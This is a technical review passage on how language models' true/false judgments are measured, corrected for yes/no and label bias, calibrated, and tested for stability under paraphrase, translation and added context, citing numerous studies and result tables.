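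That conclusion depends on a mismatched comparison. Someone who replies "No" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is choosing the first option, so the number of "No" replies should be compared with the number of times the first option was picked in the neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version but replied "No" to the third version only 1,390 times. If Huang's gap is calculated from Braun's counts for the two yes/no questions, four of the models lean toward "Yes" by 0.17 to 0.29, and GPT-4o leans toward "No" by 0.07. Some models may have trouble with the double negative. The experiment shows that wording a choice as a yes/no question changes the answers, but it is weak evidence for a general preference for "no".

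### Correcting the lean

The most direct correction for lettered options is to ask twice. In the first prompt A stands for "True" and comes first, and in the second A stands for "False". If *e* is the log-odds that the statement deserves, *a* is the combined pull of the letter A and the first position, and *v* is the pull toward the verdict "True", the two prompts give

$$\ell_1 = e + v + a, \qquad \ell_2 = e + v - a, \qquad \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2} = e + v$$

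Averaging the log-odds from the two prompts removes *a*. If *e* = 1, *a* = 1 and *v* = 0, the prompts give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50. Their average log-odds is 1, or a probability of 0.73, which is the correct value in this model. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.69. The method needs two queries for each statement and assumes that *a* is equally strong in both. It doesn't remove the verdict pull *v*, which may be the largest term for a model like Luna.

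Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, needs less computation because it estimates the model's lean once and divides it out of every judgment. It replaces the statement with something that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and treats the resulting probabilities as the model's prior, its lean without any evidence. Suppose a model gives "True" 0.75 and "False" 0.25 for a statement, but 0.60 and 0.40 for "N/A". Dividing gives 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 and 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give "True" a probability of 0.67.

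This assumes that the model's lean toward "yes" or "no" is the same for a real statement as for an empty one. It also assumes that "N/A" gives the model no evidence about truth, which is doubtful in a truth query because a model might reasonably judge an empty answer to a question to be wrong.

Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, estimates a model's lean toward one answer from 100 real questions with known answers, split equally between the possible answers. It averages the log-probability of each verdict token over these questions, then subtracts those averages from the log-probabilities for every other question. Suppose the averages are −1.6 for "Yes" and −0.4 for "No", a lean of 1.2 toward "No". If a question gets 0.35 on "Yes" and 0.65 on "No", its log-odds for "Yes" are −0.62. The correction adds 1.2, giving 0.58, so the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.64 and the verdict changes to "Yes".

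The calibration set needs equal numbers of true and false statements. If 80% were true, a good model's average log-odds should be positive, and subtracting that average would remove real information. Batch calibration, a related method, can have this problem because it takes the average from unlabeled questions, especially when a model judges its own answers, which may not be half right and half wrong.

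On the reading questions, RBCorr raised the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model by 28.9 percentage points, and contextual calibration raised it by 11.8. The instruction-tuned version started with less bias and gained 2.1 points with RBCorr and 2.8 with contextual calibration. On four-option exam questions, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points, while RBCorr changed it by less than one point. These experiments measured accuracy and the balance of replies, so they do not show whether the corrected probabilities are well calibrated.

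Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. About 10% of transfers between prompt formats succeeded, as did about 10% of those between models of the same family and about 22% of those between datasets with the same number of options. A model's lean under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its lean under a different one.

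Another option is to leave the probabilities alone and choose the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts on a set of labeled statements. If true statements mostly score between 0.10 and 0.40 and false ones below 0.05, a threshold of 0.07 separates them well. This gives the same verdicts as subtracting a constant from the log-odds and cutting the resulting probability at 0.5. It assumes that the labeled statements resemble those the model will judge later, including in the share that are true. It also fixes only the verdicts, since a P(True) of 0.30 for a statement that is almost certainly true is still a bad credence.

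Subtracting a constant from all the log-odds shifts every statement's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC of a renormalized P(True). Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by a positive constant, so it can't move a judgment across 0.5 or remove a bias toward "yes" or "no".

### Scoring the statement under two headings

*Truth in Contrast* avoids verdict tokens altogether, because it scores the statement itself under two headings, "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". By Bayes' rule, the probability that a statement *y* is true would be

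$$P(\text{true} \mid y) = \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{true})}{P(y \mid \text{false})} + \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \right)$$

where π is the share of statements that are true. Nobody knows the real probabilities of a statement among true and among false ones, so the model's probabilities under the two headings take their place. The method divides the difference in log-probability by the number of tokens, averages it over five pairs of headings and applies the sigmoid. The result is the Contrastive Factual Posterior (CFP).

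Each of the model's two probabilities may be badly wrong. A statement with rare words, for instance, has a low probability under both headings. The subtraction cancels errors that the two share. If the errors in the two log-probabilities have equal means, the same standard deviation *s* and correlation ρ, and the assumed π is right, the paper proves an upper limit on one measure of calibration error:

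$$\mathrm{CE} \le \frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The limit falls to zero as the errors become perfectly correlated. The limit applies to the full log-probabilities, but the experiments use per-token averages, which the paper describes as approximations. If a 12-token statement has a total difference of 3 in favor of "true", the sigmoid of the total is 0.95, but the sigmoid of the per-token average, 3/12, is only 0.56.

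Averaged over the eight languages, the results were as follows:

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw P(True) | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| Renormalized P(True) | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
| CFP | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |

CFP had a much lower calibration error than renormalized P(True) but ranked the statements about equally well. Its Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would get, and both versions of P(True) scored worse than 0.25. All the models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better on every measure.

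CFP's low ECE in Hindi comes partly from scores that stay close to 0.5. Its ECE was lower in Hindi than in English (0.060 against 0.158), but so was its AUROC (0.581 against 0.778). Its Hindi Brier score of 0.248 is almost the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get, and that constant has a perfect ECE on a balanced set. Renormalized P(True) ranked the Hindi statements better, with an AUROC of 0.640, despite a higher ECE of 0.163.

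The same pattern appeared across model types. Switching from base models with plain text to instruction-tuned models with a chat template lowered CFP's ECE from 0.140 to 0.088, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.736 to 0.652. Choosing between these setups by ECE alone would therefore favor the one that ranks statements worse.

CFP has no verdict token to be biased toward, but it also needs a value for π, which someone must supply from outside the model. The experiments assumed that half the statements were true, which was correct for the original data. When the researchers varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90%, the ECE rose to about 0.4 at the extremes. Using the right π brought the ECE as low as 0.04 and left the AUROC unchanged, because changing π shifts all the log-odds by the same constant.

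### When the probabilities are hidden

Many commercial services return only text, so researchers usually ask the same truth query many times and count the verdicts. If the program samples at temperature 1, the share of "True" replies estimates the probability that the model replies "True". Dividing the "True" count by all replies estimates the raw probability, while dividing it by only the replies that contain a verdict estimates the renormalized one.

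Sampling is imprecise unless there are many samples. For a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is 0.16 with 8 samples and 0.05 with 100. High probabilities are especially hard to tell apart. A model that answers "True" with probability 0.99 will do so in all 8 samples 92% of the time, which makes it look certain.

Some services let the user add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to recover a hidden probability. To test whether the renormalized probability of "True" is at least 0.8, the user subtracts 1.39, the log-odds of 0.8, from the logit of the label for "True". If the model still picks that label under greedy decoding, the probability is at least 0.8. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range with each query locates the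 probability within a range of less than 0.01 after seven queries. The method assumes that the model replies with one of the two labels, so it doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to other replies.

A researcher who only wants to know how good the probabilities are overall needs one query per statement. Plaud and colleagues estimate the Brier score by drawing a random threshold *t* for each statement. If the statement is true and the model's probability for it is below *t*, the loss is 2(1 − *t*). If the statement is false and the probability is at least *t*, the loss is 2*t*. Otherwise the loss is 0. For a true statement with a hidden probability of 0.7, the average loss over all thresholds is 0.09, which equals the squared error.

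A similar one-query estimate of calibration error was tested on four open-weight models whose real probabilities could be checked. It was much closer to the reference value than an estimate from the percentages the models stated. Recovering each probability by repeated queries took four or five queries per statement to be as accurate. However, the one-query estimate needs more statements, because it improves more slowly as their number grows.

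Models that reason before replying raise a different problem, even if their token probabilities are available. A program can read the probability of "True" after the reasoning, but that number depends on the particular chain of reasoning *r* that the model happened to write. The probability of the verdict given only the query is an average over all possible chains:

$$P(\text{True} \mid \text{query}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{query})\, P(\text{True} \mid \text{query}, r)$$

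If a chain of thought ends with "so the statement is false", the probability of "yes" at the verdict token will be close to 0, whatever the model would have concluded on another run. Reading that token in one reply therefore gives only one term of the sum over possible chains. Sampling the whole reply several times and counting the verdicts estimates the full sum.

Reasoning doesn't reliably remove the lean either. In Huang's experiment, reasoning reduced the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes/no gap by 0.70. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the effect of position (from −0.13 to −0.02) but barely changed the effect of the word. Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as the reasoning setting increased. Turning reasoning on also doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5%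 of requests at its low setting.

Huang also tried removing the reply format. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and a second model classified them. Classifiers from two companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored and never assigned opposite decisions. The results also matched the models' numerical ratings of the two courses of action well, with a median correlation of 0.87. The same procedure could be used for truth judgments, but it gives a verdict rather than a probability, so estimating a credence would still require repeated sampling. Replies such as "mostly accurate" would also need their own rule, because they don't fit a true/false classification.

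## How well calibrated are truth judgments?

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that the truth judgments of large base models could be well calibrated under favorable conditions. Later experiments with post-trained models mostly found large calibration errors, with the models assigning too much probability to wrong answers. P(True) still often ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but the size of the improvement varies a lot between tasks.

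### The 2022 experiments

The largest base model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when judging whether supplied answers were true, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was wrong more often than those probabilities implied. Calibration improved with model size. The model did poorly on multiple-choice questions with a "none of the above" option, and even 20 worked examples did not improve its results.

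The model had more trouble judging its own answers. With a fixed prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, although the largest model's scores still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones. On arithmetic, nearly all answers, including wrong ones, scored above 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues call this setting "zero-shot", although the prompt contained six worked examples they had written. In their 20-shot setting, the examples came from the same test as the question.

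The 20-shot prompts improved calibration but did little for AUROC. This may be because examples from the same test show how often answers on that test are right. A model can use that rate to set the general level of its probabilities, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

Combining the 20 examples with a list of five sampled answers, the other aid described earlier, gave the best Brier score on every task.

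Kadavath and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5. These were right far more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. The result depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and on where the scores fall relative to 0.5. If nearly every answer scores above 0.5, as in arithmetic with the fixed prompt, the cutoff excludes almost none of them, even if the scores rank them well.

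### Temperature scaling

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models they had post-trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

For a renormalized P(True), temperature scaling divides the log-odds by *T*:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_T - z_F}{T}\right)$$

Suppose a model gives a statement a P(True) of 0.95. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Dividing them by 2.5 gives 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76. This probability is calibrated if about 76% of the statements that originally scored 0.95 are true.

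Temperature scaling divides every statement's log-odds by the same positive constant, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. This holds only for the renormalized readout, because the raw probability of "True" also depends on the other tokens in the vocabulary. A higher temperature gives those tokens more probability by an amount that differs between prompts, which can reorder the statements.

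Some other corrections do damage the ranking. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compared several ways of turning raw confidence scores into probabilities. Binned calibration, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its bin, gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse, because answers in the same bin get the same score and lose their order.

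A single temperature moves all the scores towards 0.5 or all of them away from it, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. It was therefore encouraging that a temperature of 2.5 worked on three tests. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature couldn't fix.

### Post-trained models

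Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They asked the models to judge the truth of each option separately and used the probability of the "true" token as P(True). Exactly one statement in four was true. The table gives results for base models with a plain prompt and tuned models with their chat template.

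| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Brier, base | Brier, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

Every tuned model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. The average ECE was 0.10 for the base models, 0.27 for the tuned models with a plain prompt, and 0.29 with the chat template, so most of the increase came from the tuning rather than the template. The tuned models picked the right option more often than the base models when choosing among lettered answers, so they hadn't lost knowledge.

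The Brier scores are a useful check on the ECE figures, because a constant score of 0.25 would have an ECE of 0 on this test but a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE in the table, but its Brier score of 0.188 was no better than the constant's, so its judgments gave almost no information about which option was right. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly as low an ECE and a Brier score of 0.099, which it could only get by separating right options from wrong ones. Among the tuned models with chat templates, only Llama 3.1 70B had a lower Brier score than the constant.

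The tuned Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.65 on both measures, while a model that accepted every option with certainty would score 0.75 on both. Temperature scaling couldn't fix such a model, because it can't move a statement's score across 0.5. If every statement's score is above 0.5 and a quarter of the statements are true, the ECE can't fall below 0.25. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds, as corrections for label bias do, could work better.

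The same tuned models were somewhat better calibrated when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took their confidence from the option letters, with an average ECE of 0.22. With this method, the options can't all get a high score, as they can with separate truth queries. The truth queries still gave lower calibration errors than asking for a percentage, for every model and prompt format in the experiment.

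More training can undo some of the harm. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on samples of the models' own outputs restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3 models, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning also raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas fine-tuning on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

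### Short facts, mathematics and long text

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 confidence scores on models' own short answers to 12,000 factual questions, rather than on exam options supplied by someone else. The models came from four families, and the paper gives detailed results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. On questions with a single correct answer, that model was right 48.0% of the time, but its average P(True) for its answers to those questions was 0.79. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore at least 0.31, because ECE is always at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

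Wang and colleagues also listed other candidate answers in the truth query, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. The AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.76, but average P(True) also rose, to 0.88. The judgments became better at ranking answers but worse calibrated, so an improvement on one measure doesn't guarantee an improvement on the other. Estimating P(True) by sampling verdicts gave almost the same average as reading the token probability (0.79), but a lower AUROC of 0.68, probably because a limited number of samples can't reliably distinguish between high probabilities.

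Some papers use "calibration" to refer to ranking. Wang and colleagues describe AUROC results as calibration performance, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a study of yes/no confidence judgments from 20 models, defines calibration as how well confidence ranks a model's successes above its failures. A report of good calibration may therefore be based only on ranking.

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compared P(True) with various other scores on trivia questions from TriviaQA, GSM8K problems, and individual claims from generated biographies. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested P(True) on questions about data in tables. The next table compares the AUROC values for P(True) with those for confidence that the model states in words or numbers. It also includes the single-answer questions from Wang and colleagues.

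| Task | Model | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Trivia | GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mathematical word problems | Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mathematical word problems | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Claims in biographies | Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Claims in biographies | GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Facts with one right answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.58 |
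| Questions about tables | Gemini | 0.51 | 0.81 |

P(True) did better than stated confidence on mathematics and on the single-answer facts, and worse on the other tasks. In tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, it was rarely among the best methods. It ranked 11th of 16 on trivia for Llama 3 8B, behind several methods that sample more answers. Its best result was third of 12, on mathematics with GPT-4o-mini. A method in which several models collaborate scored highest there, at 0.93.

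The AUROC of P(True) on table questions was between 0.51 and 0.61 for all three models in that study. The paper concludes that asking Gemini to judge its answer in a separate step destroyed information contained in its stated confidence. Saturation could produce the same result, because when nearly all scores are close to 1, there is little difference between them to rank answers by. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reduces this kind of problem by scoring an answer against wrong alternatives.

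The biography results are also less certain than the others because Yaldiz and colleagues labelled the claims as true or false with an automated procedure based on Google searches. Wrong labels push AUROC towards 0.5. If the procedure mislabels a random 10% of claims in a balanced set, a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear as 0.74. Amit and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with a single correct long output, such as multiplying matrices or predicting what a program returns. Even with perfect labels, the scores they tested often failed to distinguish correct elements, such as one number in a matrix, from incorrect ones, though they worked better for whole lines. They tested token probabilities and stated percentages, not P(True), which could behave differently.

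### The share of true statements

A model's calibration depends on how many of the statements it judges are true. Suppose P(True) is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set. Among statements that score 0.8, four are true for every false one. Now suppose that only 20% of the statements are true, but the true ones and the false ones are of the same kinds as before. There are now four times as many false statements for each true one, so the odds at a score of 0.8 fall from 4 to 1. Only half of those statements are true. In general, if the share of true statements changes from π to π′, the correct log-odds change by a constant:

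$$\ell' = \ell + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The ranking of the statements stays the same, and so does the AUROC, as with the assumed share π in *Truth in Contrast*.

A model's accuracy affects how well calibrated it looks when it judges its own answers. A model that returns 0.9 for every answer has a calibration error of 0.42 if it answers 48% of the questions correctly and 0.05 if it answers 85% correctly, although in both cases its judgments don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Differences in calibration between models, or between easy and hard tests, can therefore mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

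This effect appears in Wang and colleagues' results on questions with several correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average P(True) fell from 0.79 to 0.75. The gap between accuracy and P(True) shrank from 31 points to 14, even though P(True) moved in the wrong direction. When Wang and colleagues pooled questions with one, two, four and six correct answers, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.67, compared with 0.73 on single-answer questions.

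A model that is well calibrated on one dataset may not be on another. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.11 on exam options but at least 0.31 on its own short answers. These tests differ in the share of true statements, the subjects, the prompts and the source of the answers, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the gap.

Training a model to judge answers doesn't remove the problem. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trained a model to judge its own solutions, with correct verdicts supplied by a program that checks mathematical answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model's verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, about chance.

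### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most of the evidence on their calibration concerns stated confidence or the probabilities of answer tokens. P(True) is harder to measure for these models because it depends on which chain of thought the model happens to write.

Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same architecture and size, and tested prompting models to reason step by step. Together, these changes improved the share of correct output by 78.2% and ECE by 60.8% relative to the original models. But they worsened AUROC by 23.3%, meaning that the models' confidence was worse at distinguishing correct output from errors. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed the improvement in ECE to higher accuracy and found no significant further effect of reasoning.

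*Know When You're Wrong* describes the same mechanism: reinforcement learning raises accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence. This mechanism would also explain why reasoning models in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) were better calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU but much worse on StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA. The paper suggests that differences in accuracy between the tests account for this.

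Higher accuracy doesn't explain every improvement in calibration, though. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five reasoning models with a group of chat models on the LifeEval test. Their average scores were almost equal, at 54.2 and 52.8, but the average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, close to their score, while the chat models' was 66.5%. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also found that the confidence reasoning models state is better calibrated, and that the benefit was larger for larger models. Forcing the models to think longer didn't reliably improve calibration further.

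Newer commercial models vary widely too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 of them to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some unanswerable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. Stated confidence can be compared across closed models because it doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the results can't be assumed to hold for P(True).

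Truth judgments also depend on whether the prompt includes the reasoning behind the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a visible chain of reasoning could mislead a model that was judging the answer. The pattern was similar when a model judged its own answer immediately after writing it. Good calibration of P(True) for a final answer alone therefore doesn't establish good calibration for the same answer with its reasoning attached, or vice versa.

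## Does rewording a claim change the judgment?

"Nicaragua borders Honduras" and "Honduras and Nicaragua share a border" are different inputs that express the same proposition, so a model with a single credence in that proposition should give both the same P(True).

Three kinds of edit should not change the credence. A researcher can paraphrase the statement, as above, or paraphrase the question about it, for instance by asking "Is this correct?" instead of "Is this true?". A researcher can also translate the statement, for instance into German as "Nicaragua grenzt an Honduras".

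Other edits add information, and then a change in credence may be reasonable. For example, "According to my atlas, Nicaragua borders Honduras" adds evidence for the claim. A cue can shift answers without giving any evidence. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of prompts about African-language content, found that assertive framing shifted answers by 9.2 to 47.0 percentage points, depending on the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work which found that chat models state more confidence in their own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user.

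Edits that preserve a claim's meaning aren't sharply distinct from edits that change it. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases are rarely identical in meaning, and that even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may differ slightly.

### Paraphrasing the statement

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, ran an early test of this on eight open-weight models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They took simple statements based on Wikipedia, half true and half false, and had a model write ten paraphrases of each. A second model checked whether each paraphrase and its original implied each other, and about eight per statement passed. They then scored the statements with several methods, including a truth query, scored by the log-probability of "Yes", and a trained probe, a small network that predicts from the model's internal activations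 whether a statement is true.

Mahaut and colleagues built ten versions of the dataset, each using a randomly chosen paraphrase of every statement. They tested how well each method of estimating credence ranked true statements above false ones, using a metric similar in purpose to AUROC. The results barely changed between versions, with a standard deviation of at most about 3 percentage points.

Scores for individual facts were much less stable than the dataset averages. Mahaut and colleagues examined individual facts only with the probe, their best method. Its score hardly changed across paraphrases for many facts, but for others the standard deviation reached 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means about half the wordings score near 0 and the other half near 1. The average can still be stable because each version of the dataset contains about the same share of badly judged statements, though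 not the same statements. A stable average therefore doesn't show that a model judges any particular claim consistently. The spread in the probe's scores also doesn't measure the spread in P(True), since the probe makes errors of its own.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence scores, including a renormalized P(True), on 11 models and four sets of open questions. They grouped each model's sampled answers by meaning and computed the standard deviation of the confidence scores within the largest group. Their stability measure is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations, so a stability of 0.95 means an average standard deviation of 0.05. Robustness is a similar measure for changes to the prompt. Most of the ten scores did well on both measures.

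A P(True) that stays the same under paraphrase is informative only if it also changes when the claim's meaning changes, because a score can easily be stable by ignoring the answer. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that depended only on the difficulty of the question had a perfect stability of 1.00 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same number. A score that returned 0 or 1 at random still had a stability of 0.72. They therefore also measured sensitivity, which is how much more a score changes between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. Most of the real scores did poorly on sensitivity.

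Verdicts from recent large models look stable under rewording, but the evidence is limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five model families ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios, with reasoning on and off. Every configuration gave both wordings the same verdict in nine or ten of the pairs. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way. A verdict can also stay "yes" while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Answers to open-ended questions are less stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models frequently answer a question correctly but fail when it is reworded, and that rewording also turns many failures into successes.

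### Paraphrasing the question

Small changes to the question can also matter. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), models checked their own answers under two versions of the prompt, and the results differed, especially on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *Look It Up* (2025) put 100 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet and compared two wordings of the request for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. That is fairly high, but a correlation would still be 1 if one wording added 0.1 to every score.

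*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) made a much larger comparison, with eight models, six languages and about 1.1 million replies. It asked both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" about each of up to 105 short moral stories. Because the questions were about morality, the sizes of the effects may not carry over to factual claims. The judgment is the share of replies that condemn the act, averaged over the two questions. The bias, *b*, is half the yes/no gap used in Huang's earlier study.

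Suppose a model replies "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 60% of the time and "no" to "Was it right?" 80% of the time. Its judgment that it was wrong is 0.70, the average of the two rates, and its bias is −0.10, a preference for "no".

With plain questions, *b* averaged −0.11 and was negative for every combination of model and language. With negative questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?", it averaged −0.04 and became positive in 19 of the 48 combinations. For GPT-6 Luna, *b* rose from −0.05 to +0.13, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from −0.12 to −0.17.

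The models' judgments had mostly not changed. After "Do you not agree?", a "yes" can mean "I agree" or "I do not agree", and the fixed scoring rule counted it as "I agree". Huang and colleagues had a judge model read the sentence that followed the "yes" or "no". That sentence contradicted the rule's score in about 31% of the replies to negative questions and 3% of the replies to plain ones. When models answered freely in a sentence, their judgments of the stories under negative and plain questions had a median correlation of 0.94.

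The rule worked well for some negative wordings and badly for others. In English, "yes" and "no" replies followed it 99% of the time for questions such as "Don't you think it was wrong?", but only 22% of the time for questions such as "Do you not agree?". A truth query of the form "Is it not true that...?" could have the same problem, and taking more samples would not fix it.

### Translating the statement

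Mahaut and colleagues also translated their statements into French and Polish. They used rank correlation to compare how the models' scores ordered the same facts in different languages. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same.

| Models | English and French | English and Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Three with 40 billion parameters or more | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Four with 7 billion parameters | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.58 |

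The larger models were clearly more consistent, though even their scores differed between languages by more than chance would explain.

*Truth in Contrast* used translations of the same statements in eight languages, so its results can be compared across languages. The AUROC of renormalized P(True) was 0.74 in English, 0.70 to 0.72 in the five other European languages, 0.64 in Hindi, and 0.63 in Thai. Putting the truth query in the same language as the statement slightly lowered the AUROC.

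A model may understand a statement less well in Thai. Similarly, someone who believes that Nicaragua borders Honduras may have no opinion about the same claim in Thai because they can't read it. An experiment in *Truth in Contrast* suggests that fine-tuning can narrow such gaps in language skill without teaching the model new truth values. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model so that its evidence score for each Hindi statement matched its score for the English original. They used the score based on true and false headings, not P(True). On held-out statements, the Hindi AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English.

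In the study by Huang and colleagues, changing the language affected moral judgments less than changing the model did. The same model's judgments in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88 and differed by 0.10 per story. Judgments from two different models in the same language had a correlation of 0.81 and differed by 0.15.

### Adding other statements

Putting other claims before a statement changes its context, so it tests something different from rewording. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, placed 100 statements, some about invented things such as a city called Norminsk, before a true one and asked whether the true one was correct. Across 21 models, the added text often made a model stop accepting more than half the true statements it had previously accepted. Invented names had this effect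 more often than familiar fictional ones.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, built a score for single beliefs. It adapts a philosophical theory on which a belief is stable if it remains probable given anything else the believer does not reject. The measurement has several steps:

1. A trained probe reads the model's internal activations for each statement and gives probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither". The examples of "neither" are about invented things.
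2. Statements that the probe classifies as true count as the model's beliefs. Statements classified as true or neither count as not disbelieved.
3. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs. With three classes it can be as low as one third.
4. For each belief *P* and each other statement *x* that the model does not disbelieve, a second probe reads the sentence "Given *x*, *P*." and estimates the probability that it is true.

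The graded stability of *P* is the share of these statements *x* that leave its probability above the threshold:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

If a model does not disbelieve 400 other statements and *P* stays above the threshold given 340 of them, its stability is 0.85.

Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for statements about the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable for their probability across models, but the correlations were modest (medians of 0.23 to 0.31), and shared features of the probes or statements could account for some of this.

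They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, and challenged the model three times as a disagreeing user might. The probability of the model's first verdict changed more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026. Its 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations.

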